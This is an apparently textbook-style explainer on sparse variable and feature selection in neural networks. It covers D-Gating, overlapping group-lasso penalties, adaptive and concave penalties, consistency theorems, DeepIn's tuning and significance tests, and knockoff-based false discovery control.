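Kolb and colleagues avoid special optimisers by changing how the network stores its weights. In the two-factor version of D-Gating, each column w becomes the product of a vector ω and a single number γ, called a gate:

w = γω.

Training applies ordinary weight decay to both parts, with the penalty (λ/2)(‖ω‖² + γ²). The penalty is smooth everywhere, so standard gradient descent works.

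The link to the group lasso is the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. For any two numbers a and b, (a − b)² is at least zero, so ½(a² + b²) ≥ ab. With a = ‖ω‖ and b = |γ|, this gives

½(‖ω‖² + γ²) ≥ |γ| ‖ω‖ = ‖w‖.

The two sides are equal when ‖ω‖ = |γ|. For w = (3, 4), whose length is 5, the left side is 13 when γ = 1 and 5 when γ = √5. Weight decay pushes the two factors toward this balance, as it does with the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU neuron. When they are balanced, the penalty equals λ‖w‖, which is the group lasso penalty.

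More gates can multiply the same vector. With D factors in all, one vector and D − 1 gates, the same inequality gives

(1/D)(‖ω‖² + γ₁² + … + γ²_{D−1}) ≥ ‖w‖^(2/D).

Three factors therefore correspond to a penalty of ‖w‖^(2/3), and four to ‖w‖^(1/2). These penalties shrink short columns more strongly than the group lasso does, and long columns less strongly.

Kolb and colleagues prove that the gated objective has the same local minima as the original objective, which is the loss plus λ times the sum of ‖w‖^(2/D). Multiplying out the factors at any local minimum of the gated objective gives a local minimum of the original. Conversely, splitting any local minimum of the original into balanced factors gives a local minimum of the gated objective. The theorem does not determine which of a network's many local minima training will reach.

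With two factors, the condition for removing a column is the same as for the proximal step. Suppose ω and γ are small and balanced, and the loss gradient for the column has length ‖c‖. Each step then multiplies both by at most about 1 − η(λ − ‖c‖), so they shrink when ‖c‖ is less than λ. With η = 0.1, λ = 1 and ‖c‖ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.95, and 200 steps shorten their product w by a factor of about 800 million. The weights do not reach exactly zero, so a cut-off is still needed. In their variable-selection tests, Kolb and colleagues set it to about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic. The exact cut-off matters little, because removed columns keep getting shorter while the lengths of the others settle.

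With three or more factors, the slope of the corresponding penalty becomes infinite at zero, so zero is a local minimum for every column, including those of useful variables. A column that gets very close to zero early in training is unlikely to recover, so starting values and early steps may matter more than they do for the group lasso. Kolb and colleagues start every gate at 1.

The factors also need time to balance. For very small steps, Kolb and colleagues show that the difference between the squared sizes of any two factors shrinks in proportion to e^(−4λt/D), where t is training time. With D = 3, λ = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the difference takes about 5,200 steps to halve, so a short run with a weak penalty may end before the gated objective matches the intended one. They tested two-factor gating on a linear regression with 200 variables in 40 groups, seven of which mattered. Above a certain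 λ, it gave the same results as a specialised proximal solver. Below that value, the factors were still unbalanced when training ended. Direct gradient descent on the group lasso gave markedly different results from the solver.

### How D-Gating compares

To select variables, Kolb and colleagues gated the first-layer columns of a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. They compared this method with LassoNet and with HSIC-Lasso, which uses a kernel-based measure of dependence to choose variables before the network is trained. They ran each method from five random starting points on six data sets with 400 to 784 input variables: spoken letters, photographs of objects, smartphone motion signals, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and Madelon, an artificial set made for testing variable selection.

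Two-factor gating was often less accurate than LassoNet or HSIC-Lasso with the same number of variables, but the three- and four-factor versions were the most accurate for almost every number of variables. The comparison may have favoured gating, because LassoNet ran without its usual final step of retraining the network on only the selected variables. Retraining removes the shrinkage that the penalty causes in the remaining weights, and the three- and four-factor penalties cause less of this shrinkage in long columns.

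The gap between two and three factors is also stronger evidence about the shape of the penalty than about the gating technique. With two factors, gating solves the ordinary group lasso, and it often did worse. No method in the comparison minimised the three-factor penalty without gating, so the results cannot show whether gating minimises it better.

With 784 inputs, four-factor gating adds only 2,352 gates to about 266,000 weights, or 0.9%. Across several kinds of network, training took up to 30% longer with small batches, but the difference largely disappeared with larger ones. On the spoken letters, using more than four factors did not measurably improve results and made training slightly less stable.

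### When rows and columns overlap

All these calculations assume that each weight belongs to one group, but every weight in DeepIn's matrix B belongs to two, its row and its column. Subgradient descent handles this overlap easily because the slopes of the two penalties add up, but the proximal formula does not, because shrinking the rows changes the lengths of the columns and vice versa.

One might apply the formula to the rows and then to the columns, or the other way round. Suppose ηλ₁ and ηλ₂ are both 1 and the gradient step has produced this matrix:

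| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned feature 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Learned feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Learned feature 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

If the row step runs first, the top row shrinks from (3, 1.2) to (2.07, 0.83). The column under x₂ now has length 0.83, so the column step sets it to zero and removes x₂. If the column step runs first, the row step removes learned feature 3 in the same way. The exact solution of the joint problem keeps x₂ and learned feature 3, so neither order gives the right answer. The top row of the exact solution is about (1.005, 0.1005, 0), and the column under x₃ contains the same two nonzero numbers. The error shrinks with the step size, so alternating is a usable approximation, but it can get borderline cases wrong.

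*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) notes that the proximal step is harder to compute when groups partly overlap than when they form a tree, with smaller groups nested inside larger ones. Rows and columns partly overlap because each row shares one entry with each column.

D-Gating has the same limitation. Its theorem requires groups that do not overlap, so it covers the columns or the rows of B, but not both at once. Extending it by multiplying each weight by a row gate and a column gate would change the penalty. If B were a single weight w, there would be three factors and the penalty would be proportional to |w|^(2/3), whereas the row and column lengths add up to 2|w|.

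### Ways to handle both directions

The joint proximal step can be computed numerically. Write its solution as V − R − C, where V is the matrix after the gradient step, R is a correction for the rows and C is a correction for the columns. No row of R may be longer than ηλ₁ and no column of C longer than ηλ₂. Within those limits, the task is to make V − R − C as small as possible. Start with C at zero and repeat two operations:

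- set each row of R to the matching row of V − C, shortened to ηλ₁ if it is longer;
- set each column of C to the matching column of V − R, shortened to ηλ₂ if it is longer.

Stopping after one round gives the same result as shrinking the rows and then the columns. In the example, the third round reaches the correct solution to the accuracy shown. *The non-overlapping statistical approximation to overlapping group lasso* (2022) credits this approach to Jenatton and colleagues, and *Fast Overlapping Group Lasso* (2010) solves the same kind of problem by turning it into a single smooth one. Repeating the rounds requires a loop inside every training step that passes over the whole of B repeatedly. If the loop stops early, only the direction it handled last, rows or columns, is sure to have exact zeros.

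Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Convex and Network Flow Optimization for Structured Sparsity*, describe two alternatives. One keeps separate copies of the weights for overlapping groups and requires the copies to agree. For B, one copy would have the row penalty and the other the column penalty, so the simple formula would work on each while the algorithm gradually brought the copies into agreement. The other alternative penalises each group's largest absolute weight instead of its Euclidean length. This still sets whole groups to zero, and a network-flow calculation gives the exact proximal step. Both methods were designed for convex problems, in which every local minimum is a global one. Neural network training lacks this property, so the guarantees for the whole optimisation do not carry over.

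Some methods for overlapping groups would defeat the purpose here. The *latent* group lasso, which Mairal and colleagues contrast with their own penalty, makes the surviving weights a union of groups, so a single surviving row would keep every input variable in use. The 2022 approximation replaces overlapping groups with non-overlapping pieces. No two weights in B share both a row and a column, so the natural pieces would be single weights, giving an entrywise penalty.

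One can also select in two stages, first gating the columns, training, and deleting the variables that drop out, then gating the rows of the smaller matrix and training again. The D-Gating theorem applies to each stage, but the outcome can depend on whether columns or rows come first, and neither stage minimises the joint objective.

Moving one of the penalties also removes the overlap. If the column penalty stays on B and a second group lasso removes learned features by penalizing the columns of the next matrix, as in the extended method of Ho and colleagues, no weight belongs to two groups. The proximal formula and the D-Gating theorem then apply to both sets of groups.

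The drawback is that the two penalty strengths no longer act separately. Let P be the sum of the column lengths in B and Q the same sum for the next matrix. Scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor can reduce the total penalty to 2√(λ₁λ₂PQ). Without a further penalty on either matrix, only the product of λ₁ and λ₂ matters, so making λ₁ four times larger and λ₂ four times smaller changes nothing. DeepIn's overlapping penalties are harder to minimise, but they allow separate control over the number of input variables and the number of learned features.

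## Choosing the shape and strength of the penalty

When a training method produces exact zeros, the number of zeros depends on the penalty strength λ. The usual way to choose λ is to train a network with each of several values, measure each network's error on held-out examples, and keep the value with the lowest error. With the group lasso, this tends to leave too many variables in the network, because a λ large enough to remove every irrelevant variable also shrinks the weights of the useful ones.

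### Why the best λ for prediction keeps too many variables

Take a regression with 50 uncorrelated variables, of which ten have large coefficients and 40 have no effect. Suppose the data are limited, so that each estimated coefficient has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The lasso moves every estimate toward zero by λ and stops at zero. The total squared error of the coefficients then determines how well the model predicts:

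| λ | Irrelevant variables kept, on average | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.86 | 16 | 26 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 100 |

The error is lowest at λ = 0.86, where the lasso still keeps 16 of the 40 irrelevant variables. At λ = 3 it removes nearly all of them, but it also shrinks every useful coefficient by 3 and predicts worse than a model with no penalty. More data do not improve the selection. With four times as many examples, the random errors and the best λ both halve, so the lasso still keeps 16 irrelevant variables. The group lasso has the same trade-off because it subtracts a fixed amount from the length of each column.

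The lasso can also select an irrelevant variable that is correlated with useful ones. Suppose the outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and an irrelevant variable x₃ has a correlation of 0.6 with each. All three have variance 1, the loss is half the mean squared error, and λ = 0.1. If the lasso left x₃ out, it would shrink the two useful coefficients from 1 to 0.9. The prediction error would then be 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which has a covariance of 0.12 with x₃. Because 0.12 is greater than λ, giving x₃ some weight lowers the objective. The solution has coefficients of 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071. A smaller positive λ reduces the third coefficient but never makes it zero. More data would not help either, because the example contains no noise.

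Luo and Halabi describe the same mechanism in networks, where the group lasso brings in unimportant variables to make up for shrinking the important ones too much. A method has *selection consistency* if the probability that it keeps exactly the right variables approaches one as the amount of data grows. The example shows that the lasso can lack this property in linear regression at every useful λ. Dinh and Ho say it is an open question whether the plain group lasso has it in neural networks, although their simulations suggest that it does not.

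### A second round with unequal penalties

The adaptive group lasso of Ho and colleagues starts with an unpenalised round of training. Dinh and Ho start with an ordinary group lasso instead, which gives the column of variable j some length ‖ŵⱼ‖. The second round then minimises

average loss + ζ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖ŵⱼ‖^q,

where ζ is the strength of the second penalty and q is a positive number, usually 2. With q = 2, a column that had length 2 in the first round gets a multiplier of 0.25, and one that had length 0.1 gets a multiplier of 100.

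In the three-variable example, the first round gives each useful variable a coefficient of 0.857 and x₃ a coefficient of 0.071, so their penalty multipliers are about 1.36 and 196. With ζ = 0.01, the second round shrinks the useful coefficients only to 0.986. The remaining error has a covariance of 0.016 with x₃, far below its penalty of 1.96, so x₃ drops out.

A column that reaches zero in the first round gets an infinite multiplier, so it stays at zero. The first round can therefore keep too many variables without harm, as a group lasso tuned for prediction usually does, but it must not drop a useful one.

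Dinh and Ho also ran the adaptive version on the 100 simulated data sets on which the plain group lasso never found exactly the ten relevant variables out of 50. Each data set had 5,000 examples. Dinh and Ho generated the outcomes from random networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, in which the irrelevant variables had zero weights, and added noise with a variance of 1. They fitted networks of the same shape. They tried seven values from 0.001 to 2 for the penalty strengths and chose the one with the lowest average error on held-out data.

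The adaptive version found exactly those ten in 63 of the 100 runs. In one run both methods produced a model that predicted a constant. In all the others the group lasso kept every relevant variable but failed to remove all the irrelevant ones. The adaptive version removed all 40 irrelevant variables in at least 99 runs, so nearly all of its 37 failures came from dropping a relevant variable. A finer grid than seven values might have prevented some of these failures. Neither objective penalized the later layers, so the scaling loophole remained and may have weakened the effect of λ.

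A test on real data gave a similar result. The Boston housing data contain 506 observations of house prices and 13 predictors. The group lasso kept all 13, and the adaptive version kept 11. Dinh and Ho then made 100 versions of the data, each with 13 extra predictors of random noise. They report that the group lasso had difficulty telling the noise from the original predictors, while the adaptive version behaved much like LassoNet, which had chosen 11 original predictors and two random ones in a similar test. Only the noise predictors have a known right answer, because nobody knows which of the original 13 affect prices. The noise predictors are also easy to recognise, because they are unrelated to everything else in the data. A useless variable that is closely correlated with a useful one would be a harder test.

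### Why the adaptive version is consistent

Dinh and Ho proved that the two-round procedure has selection consistency for a wide class of deep networks. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The true outcome is a network of the fitted architecture plus random noise, and all weights lie within fixed bounds.
- The network's size and the number of input variables stay fixed as the number of examples n grows.
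- The activation functions are *analytic*, meaning that near every point they equal a power series. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies. ReLU does not, because of its corner at zero, and neither does DeepIn's squared ReLU.
- The inputs have a positive, continuous density over a bounded region, so none is an exact function of the others.

Read literally, the last condition also excludes yes-or-no variables, such as the 625 genetic variants that Luo and Halabi used to predict survival with prostate cancer.

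Many settings of the weights produce the same predictions, so the proof works with the set H of all settings that reproduce the true function. Across H, each relevant variable's weight column has at least some fixed positive length. Otherwise, there would be a sequence of settings in H along which the column shrinks to zero. The limit of that sequence would also belong to H, but it would ignore a variable that the true function uses, which is a contradiction.

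In the first round, λ falls in proportion to n^(−1/4), and the fitted weights approach H. Dinh and Ho show this using Łojasiewicz's inequality for analytic functions, by which the excess loss is at least a constant times the distance to H raised to some power ν, so weights with a small excess loss must be close to H. The relevant columns therefore stay away from zero. The irrelevant ones shrink toward zero, because deleting them from any member of H changes no prediction and reduces the penalty.

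Suppose an irrelevant column w is still nonzero after the second round. Deleting it would raise the average loss by at most M‖w‖ for some constant M, and would reduce the penalty by ζ‖w‖/‖ŵ‖^q. As n grows, ‖ŵ‖ approaches zero, so the multiplier 1/‖ŵ‖^q grows without limit. If ζ does not fall too quickly, the reduction in penalty eventually exceeds M‖w‖. Deleting the column would then lower the objective, which is impossible if training has found the minimum, so the column must be exactly zero.

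The argument needs the group lasso in the first round. Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, had earlier allowed an unpenalised first round, but only for a network with one hidden layer and no spare neurons. In a larger network, a neuron with no outgoing weights can have any incoming weights without affecting the loss. An unpenalised first round could therefore leave irrelevant variables with columns that have large norms, which the second round would penalise only lightly. This could happen with the method of Ho and colleagues.

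The theorem gives little idea of how much data is enough. Its bound on the irrelevant columns after the first round shrinks like (log n / n) raised to the power 1/(4(ν − 1)). Halving the bound takes roughly 16 times as many examples if ν is 2, as it is in well-behaved cases, and tens of billions of times as many if ν is 10. The columns may shrink much faster than the bound requires, but ν is hard to find for a given network. The proof also assumes that each round reaches the global minimum, which network training cannot guarantee. It keeps the number of variables fixed, so it does not cover studies with far more genes than patients, which Dinh and Ho leave to future work.

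### Penalties that level off

The adaptive method needs a first fit to find out which columns are long. A *concave* penalty gets a similar effect in one round, because its slope falls as a column gets longer. Luo and Halabi apply two such penalties, both from the statistics of linear regression, to the columns of the first layer. The minimax concave penalty, or MCP, on a column of length t is

λt − t²/(2a) for t up to aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that,

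where a is a fixed constant. For very short columns it has the slope of the group lasso, λ. The slope falls steadily and reaches zero at t = aλ. The smoothly clipped absolute deviation, or SCAD, keeps the full slope until t = λ and then reduces it to zero at the same point. With λ = 1, a = 3 and a step size of 1, the proximal step changes the length of a column as follows:

| Length before | Group lasso | MCP | SCAD |
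|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

All three remove the shortest column, but MCP and SCAD do not shrink the longest. Once every remaining column is longer than aλ, both penalties add a fixed amount for each variable, whatever the size of its weights. The three- and four-factor versions of D-Gating also shrink long columns less than short ones, but they never stop shrinking them completely.

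This removes most of the conflict between selection and prediction. If the useful coefficients in the 50-variable regression are large enough that MCP does not shrink them, MCP with λ = 3 and a = 3 would remove nearly all the irrelevant variables with a total squared error of about 10, compared with 100 for the lasso. In the three-variable example, it leaves the useful coefficients at 1, so no error remains for x₃ to explain. Retraining on the surviving variables also undoes shrinkage, but it improves the choice of λ only if one compares held-out errors after retraining.

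Luo and Halabi tested the penalties on simulated outcomes that depended on four variables through a nonlinear formula with interactions. They ran each test 200 times and chose λ on held-out data. In the regression tests, the methods kept these shares of the irrelevant variables and missed these shares of the relevant ones:

| Variables | Examples | Group lasso: kept / missed | MCP: kept / missed |
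|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 86.7% / 4.4% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| 20 | 500 | 96.0% / 0.6% | 2.1% / 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 24.3% / 29.2% | 0.0% / 5.8% |

The extra 200 examples raised the group lasso's false positive rate, the share of irrelevant variables it keeps. With 1,000 variables, the group lasso kept an average of 245 and still missed more than a quarter of the relevant ones, while MCP kept an average of 4.1.

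MCP did less well in other tests. When the outcome was binary, it kept 14.4% of the irrelevant variables with 300 examples, and with 1,000 variables it missed 16.2% of the relevant ones. When neighbouring variables in the 1,000-variable regression had a correlation of 0.5, the share of relevant variables it missed rose from 5.8% to 13.4%.

The range of λ values searched may explain part of the gap. In the smaller tests, Luo and Halabi tried values from 0.001 to 0.5 for the concave penalties, but apparently only from 0.0005 to 0.002 for the group lasso. Their method also did much worse when other researchers tested it. In a simulation published with DeepIn, which used 200 uncorrelated variables, it kept 38% of the irrelevant ones.

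A concave penalty gives the objective more local minima, so the starting point matters more. When Luo and Halabi started from random weights at each λ, the selected variables changed erratically with λ. Starting from an empty network and lowering λ, the usual practice in linear regression, was no better: the network kept the same few variables and then suddenly included all of them. They therefore train a dense network at the smallest λ and raise λ in small steps, starting each step from the previous weights. The columns then drop out gradually. Since a variable that has dropped out rarely returns, they can delete its column, which reduces the computation in each later step.

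In the 2025 published version of their paper, Luo and Halabi add finite-sample guarantees of selection consistency and predictive accuracy. Their squared penalty on all the weights shrinks even the longest columns a little and requires tuning two penalty strengths together.

### Tuning four strengths in DeepIn

DeepIn uses the ordinary group lasso and has four strengths to set. Trying ten values of each in every combination would take 10,000 training runs. DeepIn instead sets them one at a time, which takes about 40, and judges each value by its error or accuracy on held-out data:

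1. λ₁, for the rows of B, with the other three at zero;
2. λ₂, for the columns of B, with λ₁ fixed at its chosen value;
3. λ₃, for the depth of the network g behind B, with λ₁ and λ₂ fixed;
4. λ₄, for the single weights in g, with the other three fixed.

The number of learned features should come first because DeepIn selects variables through those features and the size of g should match their number. Depth comes before single weights because the method favours shallow networks.

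A search of this kind can miss a combination that works well only as a whole. Suppose the held-out errors were:

| | λ₂ = 0 | λ₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| λ₁ = 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.80 |

The search would compare errors of 1.00 and 1.05 and set λ₁ to zero. It would then set λ₂ to 0.1 and stop at an error of 0.95, without trying the pair that gives 0.80. This could happen if reducing the number of learned features helps only after the noisy variables have been removed. Going back to λ₁ after setting λ₂ would find the better pair here, so a second pass through the list is a sensible check.

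The strengths also change each other's effect. Removing columns makes the rows of B shorter, so a λ₁ chosen for longer rows now shrinks each row by a larger proportion. The later penalty on g, which narrows the scaling loophole, also makes λ₁ and λ₂ effectively stronger than they were during the search. In DeepIn's objective, λ₃ multiplies the whole penalty on g, including the λ₄ term, so if the third step sets λ₃ to zero, the fourth step has no effect and the loophole stays open.

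In the simulation with 200 uncorrelated variables, DeepIn kept only 1% of the irrelevant ones. This is surprising because held-out error guides every step, which would be expected to make it keep too many variables, as the plain group lasso does. Truncating short columns may be part of the reason, since it removes them without shrinking the long ones and so lets λ₂ stay small enough for good prediction. If so, the truncation threshold should be chosen as carefully as λ₂.

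### What DeepIn's consistency theorem requires

DeepIn also has a consistency theorem. Roughly, if the penalty strengths lie in the right range and every real effect is strong enough, then with probability approaching one the trained network removes the surplus learned features, the irrelevant variables and the unnecessary weights in g. Unlike Dinh and Ho's theorem, this one covers true functions that are not networks and allows the number of input variables to grow exponentially with the number of examples, as long as the number of relevant ones grows only polynomially.

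In return, the theorem requires a *minimum signal strength*. The weakest real effect must exceed the penalty strength times the size of the smallest adequate network. For example, with a penalty strength of 0.001 and a smallest network of 500 weights, the threshold would be 0.5, and the theorem would not cover a relevant variable whose column is shorter than that. The theorem is therefore less likely to cover weak effects when the true function is complicated. Dinh and Ho need no explicit threshold because they hold the true function fixed while the data grow, so any real effect is eventually strong enough.

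The right range for the penalty strengths depends on the size of the smallest network and on how closely a network of the allowed size can approximate the truth. An analyst knows neither, and a search based on held-out error is not guaranteed to land inside the range.

The theorem also requires that, in the trained network, the penalty on any surplus group be at least as large as the amount by which the group could reduce the loss. The lasso solution in the three-variable example violates this condition because deleting x₃ would raise the loss by more than it would lower the penalty. The theorem therefore excludes such cases, whereas the adaptive group lasso handles them by changing the penalty.

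The two theorems also define success differently. Dinh and Ho require every relevant column to be nonzero and every irrelevant one to be zero. DeepIn's definition, as written, is based on the number of surviving rows, columns and weights. If five variables matter, a network that keeps four of them and one irrelevant variable has the right number of variables but not the right set.

When the groups are columns, the argument behind DeepIn's theorem identifies which variables are selected as well as how many, provided that every minimal network uses the same variables. It compares the trained network with a minimal one and shows that the groups outside the minimal network must be zero. The minimum signal strength keeps the groups inside it from being zero. If two variables are exact copies, a minimal network can use either, so only the number of variables is certain. DeepIn's significance tests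 for single variables require the right variables, not just the right number, because they treat the selected set as correct.

For learned features, we can hope to recover only the number of features, because different sets of rows can give the same predictions. *Searching for Minimal Optimal Neural Networks* (2021) addresses a similar problem, finding the number of neurons in a network with one hidden layer. It proves that the adaptive group lasso finds the right number with enough data, assuming the true function is itself such a network. Whether the plain group lasso does the same is also an open question.

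## Checking that the selected variables and features are real

The consistency theorems depend on conditions that nobody can verify on a real data set, so the selected variables and features have to be checked in other ways. Tests on simulated data, where the correct answer is known in advance, show how often a method finds it. Significance tests estimate how likely chance alone is to produce a nonzero column or row. Refitting the network on new splits of the data and from new starting weights shows how much the selection varies between training runs.

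### Simulations with known answers

Tan and colleagues tested DeepIn on artificial data with 200 input variables. They compared it with LassoNet, with DFS, which puts a selection layer in front of the network, and with GCRNet, the concave-penalty method of Luo and Halabi. The first of their four settings was an additive regression, which they ran 50 times at each of three levels of correlation between the inputs. The methods found these shares of the relevant variables and kept these shares of the irrelevant ones:

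| Correlation | DeepIn: found / kept | LassoNet: found / kept | DFS: found / kept | GCRNet: found / kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% / 1.0% | 86.4% / 20.8% | 67.7% / 35.1% | 93.0% / 38.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.7% / 9.0% | 97.1% / 57.6% | 75.0% / 45.4% | 96.1% / 82.3% |
| 0.2 | 95.9% / 6.3% | 82.4% / 20.3% | 73.4% / 37.8% | 92.6% / 47.0% |

DeepIn had by far the lowest false positive rate at every correlation level. At a correlation of 0.1, LassoNet and GCRNet found more of the relevant variables, but only by keeping most of the irrelevant ones too. At a correlation of 0.2, DeepIn's false positive rate averaged 6.3% but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Since the rate cannot fall below zero, a few of the 50 runs must have kept a large share of the irrelevant variables.

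The results for the other methods are erratic. LassoNet's false positive rate rose from 21% to 58% and fell back to 20% as the correlation increased. Correlation alone is unlikely to explain this, and tuning may have selected very different penalty strengths. Tan and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, and GCRNet kept only about 2% of the irrelevant variables in its authors' own regression tests, so the results in the table probably depend on the tuning as well as the methods.

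The simulations also test whether DeepIn keeps the right number of learned features. The true number in this setting was five, and DeepIn kept an average of 4.4, 5.3 and 4.3 at the three levels. This supports the number of features DeepIn keeps but not the individual rows, which the data do not determine.

A low false positive rate can still leave many errors in the selection. Suppose ten of the 200 variables matter. At the rates for uncorrelated inputs, LassoNet would select about nine relevant variables and 40 irrelevant ones, so 82% of its selection would be wrong. DeepIn would select about 11 or 12 variables, of which two, or 17%, would be irrelevant. The average share of irrelevant variables in the selection over repeated experiments is the *false discovery rate*. It matters more than the false positive rate to a laboratory that plans to follow up each selected gene, because with 10,000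 irrelevant genes, even a 1% false positive rate means selecting 100 of them.

A correlation of 0.2 is also low for a test of variable selection. *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning* (2021) used simulated inputs with a correlation of about 0.5 between every pair, and *GRIP2* used simulations with correlations of up to 0.8 between neighbouring variables. DeepIn's published simulations therefore give no error rates for strongly correlated inputs, such as genes that act together.

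*A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024) is an independent comparison that did not include DeepIn. In one test, an example was positive when one of two variables was above 0.5 and the other below it, so neither variable was informative by itself. In another, the positive examples formed a ring in the plane of two variables. Each data set had 1,000 examples and up to 2,046 irrelevant variables besides the two that mattered. Most of the neural methods failed even with relatively few irrelevant variables. LassoNet was among the best methods, along with random forests and other non-neural methods.

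LassoNet's good result here is compatible with its poor one in DeepIn's simulations. Passemiers and colleagues scored how many relevant variables each method ranked near the top, while Tan and colleagues counted all the variables that LassoNet kept. A method can rank variables well and still keep too many of them.

### DeepIn's significance tests

LassoNet gives no p-values, and Lemhadri and colleagues advise checking its selections with hypothesis tests or knowledge of the subject. DeepIn has one test for input variables and another for learned features.

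The null hypothesis for an input variable is that its column in the true B is zero. The estimated column contains one weight for each learned feature, and under the null hypothesis these weights differ from zero only because of noise. The test rescales the weights by their estimated noise so that they behave like independent standard normal variables, then sums their squares. With five learned features, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which averages 5 and exceeds 11.07 only 5% of the time. A sum of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.001.

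This distribution is a large-sample approximation. It requires that B have few weights compared with the number of examples and that the penalties be too weak to bias the estimates noticeably. The test is also somewhat circular because it assumes that the selection is correct, in which case every surviving variable is relevant and there are no errors to find. If the selection is wrong, the irrelevant variables that survived happened to look useful in these data, and testing them on the same data may wrongly confirm that they are relevant.

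The theory also requires B to be unique. Tan and colleagues scale each row to length 1, make its first nonzero entry positive and add a condition on the matrix's singular values, which measure how far it stretches different directions. They base the uniqueness claim on a result about additive models. In the general model y = g(Bx), these conditions do not uniquely determine the rows, because the two learned features from the first section satisfy them after scaling, and so do their sum and difference. The hypothesis that a column is zero still makes sense, but the noise in a single weight depends on which version of B one is estimating.

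The test nevertheless worked well in simulations with a correlation of 0.2. Tan and colleagues repeated it on 500 bootstrap samples, which are data sets drawn with replacement from the original one. At the 5% level, the test detected relevant variables almost every time, and for most irrelevant variables it gave a false alarm about 5% of the time.

For a learned feature, the null hypothesis is that the outcome does not depend on it once the other features are known. The test splits the examples into two parts and, on each part, trains a full model and a reduced model without that feature. It then takes the reduced model from one part and replaces first its g and then its B with those of the full model from the other part. Under the null hypothesis, the average change in the predictions, multiplied by the square root of the number of examples, is roughly normal and centered at zero.

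Such exchanges work only if the models trained on the two parts of the data learn the same rows in the same order. If one model learns x₁ and x₂ and the other learns x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each g will make poor predictions from the other model's features, whether or not any feature is irrelevant. Positive and negative changes can also cancel in the average, which would hide a real effect.

When Tan and colleagues simulated the null hypothesis by removing no feature, the test gave false alarms 3.1% of the time at the 5% level. They then removed each of ten real learned features in turn, using 4,000 examples. The test detected the loss of each of the first eight more than 90% of the time, but it detected the loss of the ninth and tenth only about 10% of the time. These two contributed little to the predictions, and the test detected their loss much more often with 10,000 examples. A learned feature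 without a significant p-value may therefore be real but weak.

### Decoy variables

*Knockoffs* are synthetic decoy variables used to limit the false discovery rate of the whole selection. The analyst generates a decoy for each input variable without looking at the outcome. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) describes the decoys as negative controls that have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but no link to the outcome beyond what the originals explain. Swapping any variable with its decoy must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and decoys unchanged.

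The network trains on the variables and decoys together, and each receives an importance score. Let Wⱼ be the score of variable j minus the score of its decoy. For an irrelevant variable, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of variables with Wⱼ at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have Wⱼ at or above t. To hold the false discovery rate to a target q, one keeps the variables with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest positive t for which

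(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

If 30 variables score at least t and two score −t or less, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30, which meets a target of 10%. Because of the added 1, a target of 5% requires at least 20 selected variables. If no threshold yields that many, the method selects no variables.

*SelectPFN* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for any prediction model, but that the ability to find relevant variables depends entirely on the score. The usual guarantee for nonlinear models also requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, which analysts normally have to estimate.

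Good decoys are hard to construct when inputs are correlated. In a common design for two variables with a correlation r of at least 0.5, each decoy has a correlation of 2r − 1 with its original, which is 0.6 when r is 0.8 and 0.9 when r is 0.95. A decoy this close to its original scores nearly as well, so a relevant variable has little chance of standing out from its decoy.

*GRIP2* scores each variable by the length of its first-layer column, averaged over the training run. The penalty on a column w is λ‖w‖^a, with a between 0.1 and 1, and a = 1 gives the group lasso. In the simulations, training draws a new random pair of λ and a every 25 steps and records each column's length before the next draw. This avoids having to choose a single penalty strength. The reasoning is that relevant variables should keep long columns under many settings, while irrelevant ones should do so only occasionally.

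One simulation had 20,000 noisy examples and 500 variables, and every fifth variable was relevant. Neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.8, so each relevant variable had close substitutes on both sides. All the methods tested stayed within their false discovery targets, and *GRIP2* found the largest share of the relevant variables. A second test used real smartphone signals and simulated outcomes, and its decoys were only approximate. *GRIP2* still met its targets, while a lasso-based method and DeepPINK, an earlier network that pairs each variable with its decoy, often exceeded theirs.

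The last test concerned resistance to seven HIV drugs, with mutations in the virus as input variables. The researchers compared the selections with a published list of positions where drug treatment favours mutations. They ran each method 50 times per drug with a target of 5%:

| Score | Listed positions found | False discovery rate | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GRIP2* | 22.2% | 4.3% | 0.53 |
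| Lasso | 19.1% | 3.7% | 0.51 |
| SHAP (attribution after training) | 7.0% | 2.9% | 0.73 |
| DeepPINK | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Overlap here is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of positions that both runs select divided by the number that at least one selects. DeepPINK selected nothing in any run, which counts as perfect agreement and a false discovery rate of zero. Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, warns that an empty selection contains no false discoveries but misses every relevant variable.

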